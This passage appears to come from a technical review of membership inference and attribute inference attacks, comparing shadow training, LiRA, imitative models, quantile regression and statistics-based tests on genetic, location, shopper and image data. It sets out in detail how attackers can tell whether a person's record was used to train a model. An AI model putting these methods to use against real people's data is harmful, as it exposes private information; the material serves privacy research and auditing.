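No real records are used. The classifier plays a similar role to the attack model in membership inference, but its prediction is about the whole dataset.

Linear regression shows why a model's outputs would contain information about the correlation between its inputs. With standardised inputs and output, the weight on the first of two inputs is (a − bρ)/(1 − ρ²), where a and b are the inputs' correlations with the output and ρ is the unknown correlation between the inputs. For a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, the two weights are 0.8 and 0.6 if ρ is 0, but 0.8 and 0 if ρ is 0.75, because the second input then adds no information beyond the first. An attacker who knows a and b can estimate the weights with a few queries and calculate ρ from them. Logistic regression behaves in much the same way. In Creţu and colleagues' tests with two inputs,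 five queries were nearly as good as thousands.

The table shows how often the attacker chose the right range. The neural networks were small, with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units.

| Data | Ranges | Chance | Without the model | Logistic regression | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic, three variables | 3 | 33.3% | 56.0% | 95.6% | 82.3% |
| Football players | 3 | 33.3% | 60.2% | 91.2% | 78.8% |
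| US communities | 3 | 33.3% | 73.6% | 86.0% | 75.6% |
| Molecules | 3 | 33.3% | 67.8% | 82.0% | 56.3% |
| Football players | 5 | 20.0% | 29.4% | 79.1% | 61.2% |
| US communities | 5 | 20.0% | 27.6% | 70.6% | 56.0% |
| Molecules | 5 | 20.0% | 28.7% | 72.0% | 41.7% |

The synthetic results, with two inputs and one output, are averages over all combinations of known correlations. The attack without the model reaches 56.0%, so that level of success requires no leak from the model. The target's data in this experiment also came from a Gaussian copula, so the attacker's assumption about the data was exactly right. Creţu and colleagues think the neural networks were harder to attack because training from different random starting points can settle on different solutions, which makes the shadow models poorer imitations of the target.

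The real datasets are a fairer test. The models predicted whether a football player's value was above the median, whether a US community had any murders, and whether a molecule was a musk. Many correlations in these datasets are close to zero, so "low" is a good guess, which helps the attack that ignores the model. With three ranges, that attack beat the attack that uses the model when the model was a neural network trained on the molecule data. With five ranges, most of this advantage disappears, and access to the model helps in every case.

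But each of these models used only three inputs, chosen at random from a much larger set. On synthetic data, the attack's accuracy against logistic regression fell from 96.1% with two inputs to 70.4% with five and 58.2% with nine, when the attack without the model scored about 49%. An attacker who already knew every other correlation reached 99.9% with nine inputs, but few attackers would know that much. This evidence gives no reason to expect accurate correlations for most pairs of inputs in a model with 600 inputs.

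### From correlations to a hidden attribute

Creţu and colleagues also use the inferred correlations to guess a missing attribute of one person. The attacker knows the rest of the person's record and the true output. They then infer the range of each correlation between inputs, generate artificial records that fit all these ranges, and select those that closely match the known part of the record. The guess is the average value of the missing attribute in the matching records.

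They tested this on the football players, using logistic regressions with three inputs, and counted a guess as correct if it fell in the right third of the attribute's distribution. The attack was right 49.7% of the time, compared with 46.5% for the best earlier attacks they tested. A random draw from the attribute's marginal distribution was right 35.3% of the time, and a version that used only the attribute's known correlation with the output was right 41.7% of the time. The correlations taken from the model added a modest eight percentage points. The procedure doesn't depend on the player having been in the training set, so the attack would presumably work about as well on other players.

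### When the statistics themselves reveal members

Published statistics that describe the private dataset itself can also reveal who is in it, without any model. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed this with a method for telling whether a known person's DNA is present in a mixture from many people. The method uses positions in the genome where people commonly differ.

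At each position, let Y be the frequency of one variant in the person's own DNA (0, 0.5 or 1), M its frequency in the mixture and Pop its frequency in a reference population. The test averages

D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

over all positions. A positive average means that the mixture is closer to the person than the reference population is.

Suppose the mixture contains equal amounts of DNA from 100 people and every variant has a frequency of 30% in the population. Someone with two copies of a variant raises its frequency in the mixture by 0.007, far less than the chance variation of about 0.03 between groups of 100 people. Averaged over 50,000 independent positions, however, the chance variation shrinks to about 0.00014, while one person's average effect stays near 0.003. Homer and colleagues tested mixtures of DNA from more than 40 people and identified every contributor, including some who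 supplied only about 0.2% of the DNA.

The same arithmetic applies to tables of variant frequencies, which genetic studies often published, partly to avoid exposing individual records. *Needles in the Haystack* (Braun, Rowe and colleagues, 2009) reports that many data sources withdrew their tables in response.

A table reveals more about who is in the dataset when it covers more features and fewer people. With s independent features, n people and exact population figures, a good test puts members' scores about √(s/n) standard deviations above those of non-members. For 50,000 genetic positions and 1,000 participants, that is about 7. For 600 products and 10,000 shoppers, it is 0.24, so the test would be little better than guessing. Wu and colleagues describe statistics-based synthesis as sampling from the marginals of the target's training set, whereas Shokri and colleagues refer to statistics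 about the population. The difference hardly matters for the shopper model, but an attacker who had training-set marginals for a small genetic study might be able to infer membership directly from them, without shadow models.

Attacks on statistics also do worse when they ignore dependence between attributes. *A Bayesian Approach to Membership Inference for Statistical Release* (Oakley, Stites and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dataset in which half of the attributes are copies of one another. A test that assumes independence counts the same evidence many times, and this outweighs the evidence from the useful half. An attacker who knows which attributes are copies can leave the extra ones out, but one who drops the wrong half does worse than random guessing.

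Their own attack uses a Bayesian network, which gives the probabilities of each attribute's values conditional on a few other attributes. The attack outperformed two standard marginal-based attacks on five commonly used networks. An attacker could learn such a network from a comparable dataset. They give the example of a 2025 data breach at Columbia University that affected more than 870,000 people, many of them applicants. An attacker could use the stolen records to learn how applicants' attributes depend on one another, then attack the admissions statistics of other Ivy League universities.

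### Synthetic people from a released table

A released table can sometimes supply the data needed to attack it. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (Guan, Cretu and colleagues, 2024) attacks tables that count how many of 1,000 people visited each part of a city in each hour. An earlier attack in *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (Pyrgelis and colleagues, 2017) trains a classifier on many such tables, half of which include the target person's visits. To make those tables, the attacker needs real movement records from many other people, which are hard to get.

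Guan and colleagues replace these people with artificial ones. They use the released table to estimate how popular each area is, how busy each hour is and how many visits people make on average. For each artificial person, they draw a number of visits, a starting area and a connected group of areas around it. They then draw the place of each visit from that group and its time from the citywide pattern. Restricting visits to nearby areas adds some dependence that the marginals lack, and the attacker needs only a map to do it.

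They tested the attack on phone records from a Latin American city and on geotagged tweets from Milan. The attack had an AUC of 0.99 with either real or artificial people, which means that a randomly chosen member scored higher than a randomly chosen non-member 99% of the time. The artificial people probably work so well because they only have to form a realistic crowd, while the visits the classifier has to detect are the target person's own real visits. Shadow models trained on artificial shoppers lack this advantage because all their training records are artificial.

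### Coarse, distorted and outdated figures

Published figures are often imprecise, but small errors in the marginals may matter less than missing dependence. If the attacker samples from old marginals rᵢ instead of the current pᵢ, the total loss is the loss from ignoring dependence plus the sum of the divergences D(pᵢ‖rᵢ). For example, if the share of shoppers buying each of the 600 products has risen from 50% to 60% since the figures came out, using the old marginals adds about 0.03 bits per product, or 17 bits in total. Ignoring the dependence between pairs of products adds 83 bits.

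Creţu and colleagues' results also suggest that rough marginals can be good enough. When they described each variable with 5 intervals instead of 100, the attack's accuracy against logistic regression on the football data fell from 91.2% to 82.9%, still well above the 60.2% achieved by the attack that doesn't use the model.

An attacker can also partly undo deliberate distortion. Some publishers replace small counts with zero, which makes popular places look even more dominant. Guan and colleagues compensate with a logarithmic transformation that raises low frequencies relative to high ones. Random noise has the opposite effect because it makes mostly empty areas look about equally busy. To correct for this, the researchers raise each estimated frequency to a power above 1 and rescale. To correct the number of visits per person, they generate an artificial table, apply the same privacy measure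 to it, compare its total with the real table's and adjust the number accordingly. The attack's AUC remained above 0.9 on both datasets under common privacy settings, including noise designed to hide any single visit.

Figures from the wrong population can cause much larger errors. Braun and colleagues applied Homer and colleagues' test to two groups of about 1,000 women from a breast cancer study, with a threshold that should have wrongly flagged 5% of outsiders. The test flagged 69% of 200 other women from the same study, about 94% of a separate sample of Americans of European descent, and everyone in a sample of Yoruba people.

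Part of the problem was that neighbouring genetic positions correlate. With 481,382 positions, an average correlation of 0.00001 makes the scores' true spread about 2.4 times what the test assumes. Using 50,000 positions reduced the false positives among the women from the same study to 21%, while the test still found 96.3% of the people in the two groups. Differences in ancestry caused the rest of the problem by shifting the scores of entire populations. The scores of members and non-members from the same study remained clearly separate, so a better threshold would have helped within that study, but an attacker would need suitable genotypes to find it.

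A correlation that is accurate for a whole population can also be wrong for groups within it. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) found correlations ranging from −0.17 to −0.55 across groups in one training set, so an attacker who used a single overall figure would misjudge some groups much more than others.

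## How close must a public dataset be?

A public dataset of real records keeps the combinations of features that sampling from published statistics loses. But the records come from a different shop, city or camera than the target's training data, and this difference may make an attack less effective. Attackers can use public data to infer membership, copy a model, reconstruct its training images or prompt a language model. For membership inference, researchers have tested data of varying closeness to the target's, from slightly scrambled records to newsgroup posts used against an image classifier.

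### Scrambled location records

The researchers who introduced shadow training tested the smallest difference, using the noisy location records mentioned earlier. The records came from the check-ins of 5,010 people in Bangkok on Foursquare, a social network for sharing your location. Each record had 446 yes/no features, 318 showing which areas of the city a person had visited and 128 showing which types of venue. The target model, built with Google's service, sorted people into 30 groups.

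| Features flipped | Precision of the attack |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.678 |
| 10% | 0.666 |
| 20% | 0.613 |

Even with unaltered records, the attack was only 0.076 more precise than a crude attack that needs no auxiliary data, so small drops in precision matter. The crude attack answers "member" whenever the target classifies a record correctly. The target was right about all of its training records and 66% of others, so with equal numbers of members and non-members, the crude attack would have a precision of 1/(1 + 0.66), or 0.602. Flipping 10% of the features removed about a sixth of the 0.076 gain, and flipping 20% removed most of it.

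The noise was heavier than the percentages suggest. If someone's record showed 40 areas and venue types, flipping 45 of the 446 features at random would erase about 4 real visits and add about 41 false ones. Surprisingly, shadow models trained on such records worked almost as well as the originals.

But random flips are a poor imitation of a different population. They affect every feature equally, whereas people in another city would differ systematically from people in Bangkok. A public dataset from Jakarta would contain realistic records, but 318 of the 446 features are areas of Bangkok, so the attacker would have no values for them.

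### Judging each record separately

Most of the later tests involve the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues. Original shadow training learns one rule per class, whereas LiRA estimates what the target would output for a particular record if that record had not been in the training set. The "offline" version, which needs less computation, works as follows.

1. Train many shadow models on random samples of the auxiliary data, which do not include the record under test.
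2. Send the record to every shadow model and read p, the probability of the record's true class. Convert it to log odds, φ = log(p/(1 − p)).
3. Fit a normal distribution to these values, with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
4. Send the record to the target and convert its probability in the same way. The score is the share of the fitted distribution that lies below the target's value. A score very close to 1 suggests a member.

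Suppose the target gives the right class a probability of 0.99, or log odds of 4.6, for each of two photographs. The first is a plain side view of an aeroplane. The shadow models' log odds for it average 4.0 with a standard deviation of 1, so about 28% of models that never trained on it would be at least as confident as the target. The second shows an aeroplane from an odd angle. The shadow models average 0 on it with a standard deviation of 1.5, so only about 0.1% of models that never trained on it would reach 4.6. The target's confidence is therefore good evidence of membership only for the second photograph.

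Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, but their log odds are roughly normal, so the attacker can use a limited number of models to estimate how unusual an extreme value is. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, comparing each record's loss (the model's error on it) with the shadow models' average found 1.3% of members. Switching to log odds raised this to 4.7%, and also sending slightly shifted and mirrored copies of each image raised it to 7.1%.

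The full, "online" version trains some shadow models with the record and some without, fits a normal distribution to each group's outputs on that record, and compares how likely the target's output is under the two distributions. This version found 8.4% in the comparison described earlier. But the attacker has to train new models after learning which records to test.

Both versions depend on shadow models that behave on the record as the target model would. If the auxiliary photographs differ enough from the target's training data, the estimates of μ and σ will be wrong, possibly by different amounts for different records.

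### From CIFAR photographs to ImageNet photographs

Carlini and colleagues tested this with CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with 210,000 ImageNet images of the same ten kinds of object. They ran the offline attack with 128 shadow models, and every model trained on 50,000 images. In the first test, the attacker's pool included the target model's own training images. In the second, the attacker had only other images from the same mixture. In the third, the target trained on CIFAR-10 and the attacker had only the ImageNet images. The third test involves a distribution shift, meaning that the auxiliary data and the training data come from different populations.

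The first two attacks did equally well. At least in this test, then, an attacker with data from the right population did not need the target's own records. This makes it less worrying that the two sets overlap in many experiments because the researchers had too few images to keep them apart.

Being unable to train shadow models on the record under test may weaken an attack more. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared an online attacker, who could include the records under test in shadow-model training, with an offline attacker, who had only separate data. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, LiRA identified 18.0% of members online and 2.7% offline at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This gap is much larger than the one on Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model.

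In the third test, with ImageNet pictures, LiRA found fewer members at low false-positive rates, but its AUC, which measures the ranking as a whole, was much higher than without the shift. Carlini and colleagues called this surprising and left the explanation to future work.

One possible explanation is that offline LiRA ranks most records poorly even with matching data. In Du and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, its balanced accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 75.1% for an attack that treats records with low loss as members. Correcting for each record's difficulty helps identify a few members with confidence but seems to make the ranking of the others worse. Shadow models trained on ImageNet pictures may give a weaker correction for CIFAR photographs. LiRA would then behave more like the simple loss attack, with better average performance and fewer confident identifications. The targets may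 also have differed. If the target in the first two tests was trained on the mixture, the one trained on CIFAR-10 alone may have been easier to attack on average.

The shift would also affect the threshold, which an outsider has to set using the shadow models. A target trained on CIFAR-10 will probably be more confident about new CIFAR photographs than shadow models trained on ImageNet pictures are. If the difference is one standard deviation, a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of non-members will flag about 1.8% of them.

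### The same shift in reverse

In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse case, in which the target model was trained on the ImageNet part of CINIC-10 and the attacker had only CIFAR-10 images. They ran LiRA and three other attacks that use shadow models. The first, the reference attack, is similar to LiRA. The second, difficulty calibration, subtracts a shadow model's loss on the record from the target's. The third, the loss-trajectory attack, trains copies of the target and of a shadow model and compares how the loss on the record changes as the copies learn.

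In the "matched" columns below, the target and the attacker both used a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, so the matched and unmatched results are for different target models. The last two columns show the share of members the attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | AUC, matched | AUC, shifted | Members found, matched | Members found, shifted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
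| Loss trajectory | 0.673 | 0.501 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Reference | 0.615 | 0.506 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| LiRA | 0.601 | 0.505 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Difficulty calibration | 0.623 | 0.499 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Ensemble, coverage | 0.898 | 0.781 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Ensemble, majority vote | 0.865 | 0.775 | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Ensemble, stability | 0.807 | 0.796 | 0.9% | 1.1% |

With the shift, all four single attacks fell to chance, at between 50.3% and 50.7%. An attacker with no auxiliary data could have done better by guessing "member" whenever the target classified an image correctly, if the ImageNet target was about as overfitted as the model trained on the mixture. The mixture model classified 80.4% of its training images and 60.5% of other images correctly, so this guess would have a balanced accuracy of 60% against it. Comparing the ImageNet target's output with that of unsuitable shadow models probably hid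 evidence of membership in the target's output.

It is unclear why LiRA's AUC rose in one direction and fell to chance in the other. Wang and colleagues used 20 shadow models instead of 128 and trained each model on 15,000 images instead of 50,000. Either difference could matter, as could the direction of the shift.

The ensembles did far better. Wang and colleagues ran each of the four attacks six times with different random seeds and combined the results. The stability version flags a record if all six runs of any one attack classify it as a member. The majority version requires more than half of the runs, and the coverage version only one. With the shift, the stability ensemble found 1.1% of members (about 165 of 15,000) and wrongly flagged about 15 of 15,000 non-members.

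Combining scores that contain no information about membership cannot create any, so the ensembles could recover only if the single attacks' scores contain information that their AUC does not show. For example, members' scores might vary less from run to run than non-members' scores, even if the averages are the same. Without evidence of such a mechanism, the single attacks' collapse is a more reliable result than the ensembles' recovery.

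### Shadow models that copy the target

Another way to improve poor shadow models is to make them resemble the target more closely. Ordinary shadow models train without any information from the target. Du and colleagues replace them with "imitative" models in two stages.

In the first stage, the attacker sends the auxiliary records to the target and trains a model to reproduce its probabilities, penalising squared differences between the two models' log probabilities. With 100 classes, the true class and the most likely wrong class are each weighted 11 times as heavily as any other class, because their probabilities are the most informative about membership. The trained model imitates the target's behaviour on non-members.

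In the second stage, the attacker picks from each class the 100 auxiliary records on which the target has the lowest loss, and continues training the imitative model on them in the normal way. Because these records are now members of the imitative model's training set, its outputs for them show roughly how the target would respond to a member of the same class.

To test a record, the attacker computes a confidence score s from the target's output, similar to the log odds in LiRA. The average score that the first-stage models give the record is s_out, and the average score that the second-stage models give their own members of the same class is s_in. The attack then computes

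Λ = (s − s_out)² − (s − s_in)².

If s is 4, s_out is 1 and s_in is 5, then Λ is 9 − 1 = 8. This suggests membership because the target's score is much closer to s_in than to s_out.

The attack works well with matching data. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier, it used 10 pairs of imitative models and found 3.4% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with 0.9% for offline LiRA with 256 shadow models. It took under 7 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 142 hours for LiRA. On the shopper data, it found 9.5% of members, while LiRA found 0.06%, less than random flagging would find.

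An attacker with public data normally queries the target only about the records under test, but imitation also takes at least one query for each auxiliary record. That is far fewer than the 156 per record that model-based synthesis needed. Imitation still works if the target returns only its most likely class, but less well, and the share of members found on CIFAR-10 falls from 3.4% to 2.0%.

Distribution shift remains a problem even with imitation. Du and colleagues repeated the test with a CIFAR-10 target and an attacker who had ImageNet images. They report a noticeable drop, mainly in members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate, although balanced accuracy remained strong. They think two errors accumulate. The imitative models match the target on ImageNet images but may diverge from it on CIFAR images, and ImageNet members are poor stand-ins for CIFAR members.

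### When one class is missing

In all of these tests, the attacker had examples of every class. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* removes one class from the attacker's data and then tests the attack on records from that class. One motive is checking whether a company trained a model on child sexual abuse material. Auditors generally cannot legally hold such images, so they cannot train shadow models on them. A public medical dataset could leave a similar gap if it contained no patients with a rare diagnosis.

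Shadow models fail here because a classifier learns to give a label high probability from examples that have the label. If no training example has that label, the classifier can reduce its error by giving it almost no probability for any input. A shadow model trained without flowers will therefore give "flower" a probability close to zero, even for photographs of flowers.

Suppose the shadow models give "flower" a probability of 0.0001 for a flower photograph, a log odds of about −9.2, with a standard deviation of 1. The target, unlike the shadow models, trained on flowers. It gives a new flower photograph a probability of 0.7 and one from its training set 0.95, which are log odds of 0.8 and 2.9. These are 10 and 12 standard deviations above the shadow models' average, so LiRA would treat both photographs as certain members of the training set.

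An evaluator could raise the threshold until it excluded most non-members, but the shadow models' average would still not reflect how hard a particular flower is to recognise. If the average is about equally low for all flowers, subtracting it barely changes their ranking, and LiRA amounts to a single threshold on the target's confidence. If the average varies for irrelevant reasons, LiRA does worse than a single threshold.

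The researchers tested this on CIFAR-100, grouping its classes into 20 broader ones and withholding each in turn. LiRA's performance fell to about that of a single threshold. RMIA, a newer attack that also compares the target with models trained on auxiliary data, often did worse, although the researchers let it use some images from the missing class when computing its scores. A version of LiRA that ignores the true label and uses the gap between the two highest outputs did worse than the original on CINIC-10.

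### Learning a threshold from the target's own outputs

Quantile regression, which Bertran and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids shadow models and instead learns how confident the target tends to be about different kinds of non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* uses this method.

1. Send every auxiliary image to the target. For each one, record s = log(p₁/p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest probabilities. The attacker assumes that none of these images are members.
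2. Train a network to predict s from the image. For a given image, it outputs a mean and a standard deviation.
3. Choose a false-positive rate, such as 1%, and compute the value that a non-member like this one should exceed only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution, it is the mean plus 2.33 standard deviations.
4. Send the record under test to the target and flag it if its score is above its own threshold.

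The name comes from a more direct version that predicts the threshold itself. For a false-positive rate α, a network that predicts ŝ when the true score is s pays a penalty of

max{α(ŝ − s), (1 − α)(s − ŝ)}.

With α = 1%, the penalty per unit of error is 99 times as large for predicting too low as for predicting too high. The average penalty is smallest when 1% of the scores are above the prediction. This penalty is hard to minimise in practice, so the researchers fitted a normal distribution instead.

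Like LiRA, this gives each record its own threshold, but no model has to recognise the missing class. The network only has to predict the target's confidence from an image, and some of the features that affect confidence, such as a cluttered background or an object partly out of view, are probably common to many classes. An attacker with no images of flowers can use photographs of other things to learn that the target is usually less confident about cluttered images.

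Averaged over the 20 classes, quantile regression found 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 1.4% for LiRA and 1% for random flagging. On one class, quantile regression found 11 times as many members as the attacks with shadow models. The samples were small, with about 1,245 members and 500 non-members per class. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an attack wrongly flags 5 non-member images per class, while quantile regression correctly flags about 47 members on average and LiRA about 17. The factor of 11 is less reliable than the averages because it comes from one class.

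Quantile regression's advantage over RMIA also varied between datasets and was small on CINIC-10. On Texas hospital records with 10 of the 100 procedures withheld, quantile regression found up to twice as many members as RMIA. On newsgroup posts with 2 of 20 topics withheld, it found up to six times as many. By AUC, the image results were inconclusive, and RMIA did better on the ten-class images.

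On ImageNet, the researchers removed far more classes. Quantile regression found about 3.8% of members in the removed classes, whether 100 or 900 of the 1,000 classes were missing. In a separate test with only 10 images of every class, the attacker found 3.9% of all members, compared with 9.0% using the full set of about 401 images per class. A small but varied public dataset may be about as useful as a larger one that covers only some of the classes.

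The researchers also prove when the intended false-positive rate should carry over to a population with classes missing from the attacker's data. It does if the ratio of an image's frequency in the new population to its frequency in the attacker's data is a weighted sum of the features in the network's last layer. Roughly, this means that the features of the missing class resemble those of a different mixture of the attacker's images. In a rough check using two-dimensional summaries of the features, the condition fit worst on CINIC-10, where the attack had its smallest advantage. The theorem does not predict how many members the attack will find.

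### Newsgroup posts against photographs

In 2019, Salem and colleagues used a much less similar dataset. They trained a single shadow model on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 20,000 online posts on 20 topics, and used it to attack a CIFAR-100 image classifier. The attack had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.93. With a shadow model trained on other CIFAR-100 images, both were 0.95.

This is possible because their attack model takes only the three highest probabilities in the target's output, sorted from high to low, and doesn't use the input or the class. The shadow model only supplies examples of what those probabilities look like for members and non-members of some training set, and doesn't imitate the target. An attack model that learns to classify (0.98, 0.01, 0.005) as a member and (0.45, 0.2, 0.1) as a non-member can apply the same rule whether the classes are newsgroup topics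 or types of animal.

Salem and colleagues called this a data-transferring attack and tried it on many pairs of datasets. In some cases, a different kind of data worked better than data of the same kind as the target's. Records of shoppers sorted into 10 styles gave a precision of 0.93 against the newsgroup classifier, compared with 0.88 for other newsgroup posts. But with Google's service, the Bangkok location records gave a precision of 0.80 against a model that sorted shoppers into 100 styles, compared with 0.90 for other shoppers' records.

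Newsgroup posts are unlikely to be a better substitute for photographs than a collection of photographs with one class missing. The two experiments differ in the attack, the target and the measure of success, and all three differences make the newsgroup result look stronger.

LiRA needs shadow models that can process the record under test and give a sensible probability for its class. A newsgroup classifier cannot take a photograph as input. LiRA gets its precision from comparing models on the same record, and that comparison fails when the shadow models lack the record's class. Salem and colleagues' attack does not use this comparison, so it avoids this problem.

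Their target model was also extremely overfitted, classifying essentially all of its training images correctly but only 22% of other images. An attacker who knew the true classes could guess "member" whenever the model was right and achieve a precision of 0.82, a recall of about 1 and a balanced accuracy of 89%. The newsgroup attack's precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 6% and a balanced accuracy of 93.5%. The shadow model therefore improved on the balanced accuracy of this crude method by less than five percentage points, although it did not need the true classes.

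The target in the missing-class experiment had only 20 broader classes to separate and a test accuracy of about 76%, so the gap between its training and test accuracy was at most 24 points. The gap matters for quantile regression too. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* tested stronger weight decay, a standard measure against overfitting. The share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 4.6% to 2.5% and then to 1.25%, but the target's test accuracy also fell, to 65% and then 55%.

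The measures also differ. Carlini and colleagues ran several attacks on one CIFAR-100 model with 60% test accuracy, using shadow models trained on data from the same population.

| Attack | Balanced accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single threshold on the loss | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Original shadow training | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| LiRA, online | 82.6% | 27.6% |

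A single threshold identifies no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, although its balanced accuracy is nearly as good as LiRA's. An attacker who looked only at balanced accuracy might reasonably not bother to find close auxiliary data. Salem and colleagues tested the newsgroup attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, and reported only precision and recall. If 1% of the candidates were members, the attack's precision would fall from 94% to about 14%.

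The required closeness therefore depends on the attacker's goal. If the target model is badly overfitted, an attack model can learn from almost any public dataset that members get very confident predictions. Quantile regression needs records that the target can process, but they don't have to cover every class. To identify individual members with few mistakes, the best attacks need auxiliary data from nearly the same population as the target's training data. The 2025 tests suggest that even ImageNet and CIFAR images of the same ten kinds of object can differ too much.

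Even the crude attack does not work with every dataset. Salem and colleagues found that it did not transfer between MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a dataset of shoppers sorted into 10 styles. They plotted the top three probabilities for members and non-members of pairs of datasets. For newsgroup posts and CIFAR-100, the members of both datasets formed one cluster and the non-members another. The digits and shoppers formed no clear clusters. The plot explains the failure afterwards, but an attacker could not use it to choose a dataset, because drawing it requires knowing some of the target's members.

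## Which source gives the strongest membership attack on the same model?

Only one published experiment appears to compare several sources of auxiliary data on the same target model. Shokri and colleagues attacked the Google-trained shopper model with three sets of shadow models. One set was trained on real shoppers' records, another on records sampled from the marginals, and the third on records synthesised by querying the target.

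Real records gave the strongest attack, and the second strongest came from a different kind of artificial record depending on the measure. The precision and recall in the table are published figures. The other columns are calculated from them for 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. The last row is the crude attack that uses no auxiliary data and labels a record a member whenever the target model predicts the right style.

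| Auxiliary data | Precision | Recall | Members found | Non-members wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real shoppers | 93.5% | 99.4% | 9,940 | 690 | 96% |
| Sampled from marginals | 79.5% | 99.1% | 9,910 | 2,560 | 87% |
| Synthesised from the model | 89.6% | 52.6% | 5,260 | 610 | 73% |
| None | 60.4% | 99.9% | 9,990 | 6,560 | 67% |

The calculation assumes that the published figures pool all 100 purchase styles instead of averaging over them.

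### Precision or recall

With model-based synthesis, the attack wrongly flagged even fewer non-members than it did with real records, but it missed almost half of the members. With marginals, it found nearly every member but also flagged a quarter of the non-members. Model-based synthesis therefore gives higher precision, while marginals give higher recall and balanced accuracy.

The introduction to Shokri and colleagues' paper gives the accuracy of the attack with fully synthetic data as 90%, but that figure matches the precision. The balanced accuracy was about 73%, six percentage points better than the crude attack.

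Which source an attacker should prefer depends on how much a false accusation hurts them. Using marginals identifies 4,650 more members but also adds about 1,950 false accusations. Someone compiling a mailing list of a shop's customers would accept that, because a wrong name does them almost no harm, but someone planning to accuse people publicly might not. With equal numbers of members and non-members, marginals are the better choice unless the harm to the attacker from a false accusation is more than about 2.4 times the benefit of a correct one.

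That changes if members are rare. If only 1% of the candidates are members and the attack's error rates stay the same, each extra member found using marginals comes with about 41 extra false positives. Precision falls to 12.7% with real records, 8.0% with model-based synthesis and 3.8% with marginals. Model-based synthesis is also proportionally much further behind real records than on the balanced test, where the two differed by only four points.

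These figures cover only one threshold per source, so they may not show which source ranks the shoppers better. An attacker with marginals could flag fewer people by requiring more confidence from the attack models. Dropping flags at random until 5,260 members remained would leave about 1,360 false accusations, more than twice as many as with model-based synthesis. A stricter threshold should do better than that, because it would drop the least confident flags first. If it left fewer than 610 false accusations while still flagging 5,260 members, marginals would be better for both kinds of attacker. Shokri and colleagues did not publish the full trade-off for each source, so we can't tell whether it would.

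### Rare purchase styles

With model-based synthesis, the attack's precision was below 10% on a few rare purchase styles, each making up less than 0.6% of the target's training data. There were very few suitable records for the search to find for these styles. For most other styles, precision was close to what it was with real records.

The shortage of records explains why the attack models for these styles were poor, but not why they did worse than guessing. If a style has 30 members and 30 non-members in the test, random guessing gives a precision of about 50%. The attack models may have flagged almost no records as members. A model that flags only two records, both non-members, has a precision of zero. Alternatively, the models may have learned a pattern from a few odd synthetic records that is wrong for real shoppers. Recall for each style would help to separate these explanations, but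 the published comparison gives recall only for all styles together.

Rare styles can't explain the low overall recall. Even ten of them would contain fewer than 600 of the 10,000 members, and the attack missed 4,740, so most of the people it missed must have had more common styles. Finding more records for the rare styles would help the attacker with only a small group of people. A more likely cause of the low recall is the exaggerated gap between members and non-members in shadow models trained on unrealistic baskets.

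### Unequal conditions

The three attackers also had different amounts of data. The last two rows below assume that every shadow model had the usual 10,000 training and 10,000 test records.

| | Real shoppers | Marginals | Model-based synthesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records available | about 177,000 | 187,300 | 30,000 |
| Shadow models | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Labelled outputs for the attack models | 400,000 | 400,000 | 160,000 |
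| Average overlap between two shadow training sets | 6% | 5% | 33% |

With model-based synthesis, the 100 attack models averaged about 1,600 examples each instead of 4,000, and those examples came from shadow models that shared much of their training data. Either factor could have weakened the attack, regardless of the quality of the records.

The number of shadow models probably matters less than it seems. Salem and colleagues varied it from 1 to 10 on four datasets, including the shopper data with 100 styles, and found no significant difference in precision or recall. But they trained a single attack model for all classes, which needs fewer examples than 100 separate attack models. *Towards Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks* separately varied the size of the shadow dataset and the noise in it, and found that both mattered less than noise in the record under test. These results are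 some evidence that the smaller pool does not explain the whole loss of recall, but the experiments varied the amount of real data, and artificial records might behave differently.

The comparison also favours the attackers who had real records or marginals. The real records were a random sample of the dataset that supplied the target's training data, which is better data than most outsiders could get. The marginals presumably came from that dataset too, so they had none of the errors of an old market survey. The attacker who synthesised records had only the target's outputs to work from.

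None of the attackers had a public dataset from another shop. The closest evidence comes from Salem and colleagues' attack on another shopper model built with Google's service. Their precision and recall imply a balanced accuracy of about 90% when the attacker used other shoppers' records and 79% when it used the Bangkok location records. This loss of about ten points is similar to Shokri and colleagues' loss from switching to marginals and less than half of their loss from switching to model-based synthesis. The comparison is rough because the attack and the target were different, but it suggests that even unrelated real records can work about as well as artificial ones when the score is average accuracy.

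### One overfitted model

All three sets of results come from one badly overfitted target model. Google closed the service in April 2018, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly.

In Shokri and colleagues' other results, the attack's precision varied with the target model. With real auxiliary data and the same shoppers, the median precision across styles was 94% against Google's model but 74% against the model that Amazon's service built with its default settings. Against a neural network they trained themselves, overall precision was 87%. When they retrained the network with a penalty on large parameters, a standard measure against overfitting, its accuracy on new shoppers rose from 66% to 72% and the attack's precision fell to 73%. That is lower than the precision with marginals against Google's model.

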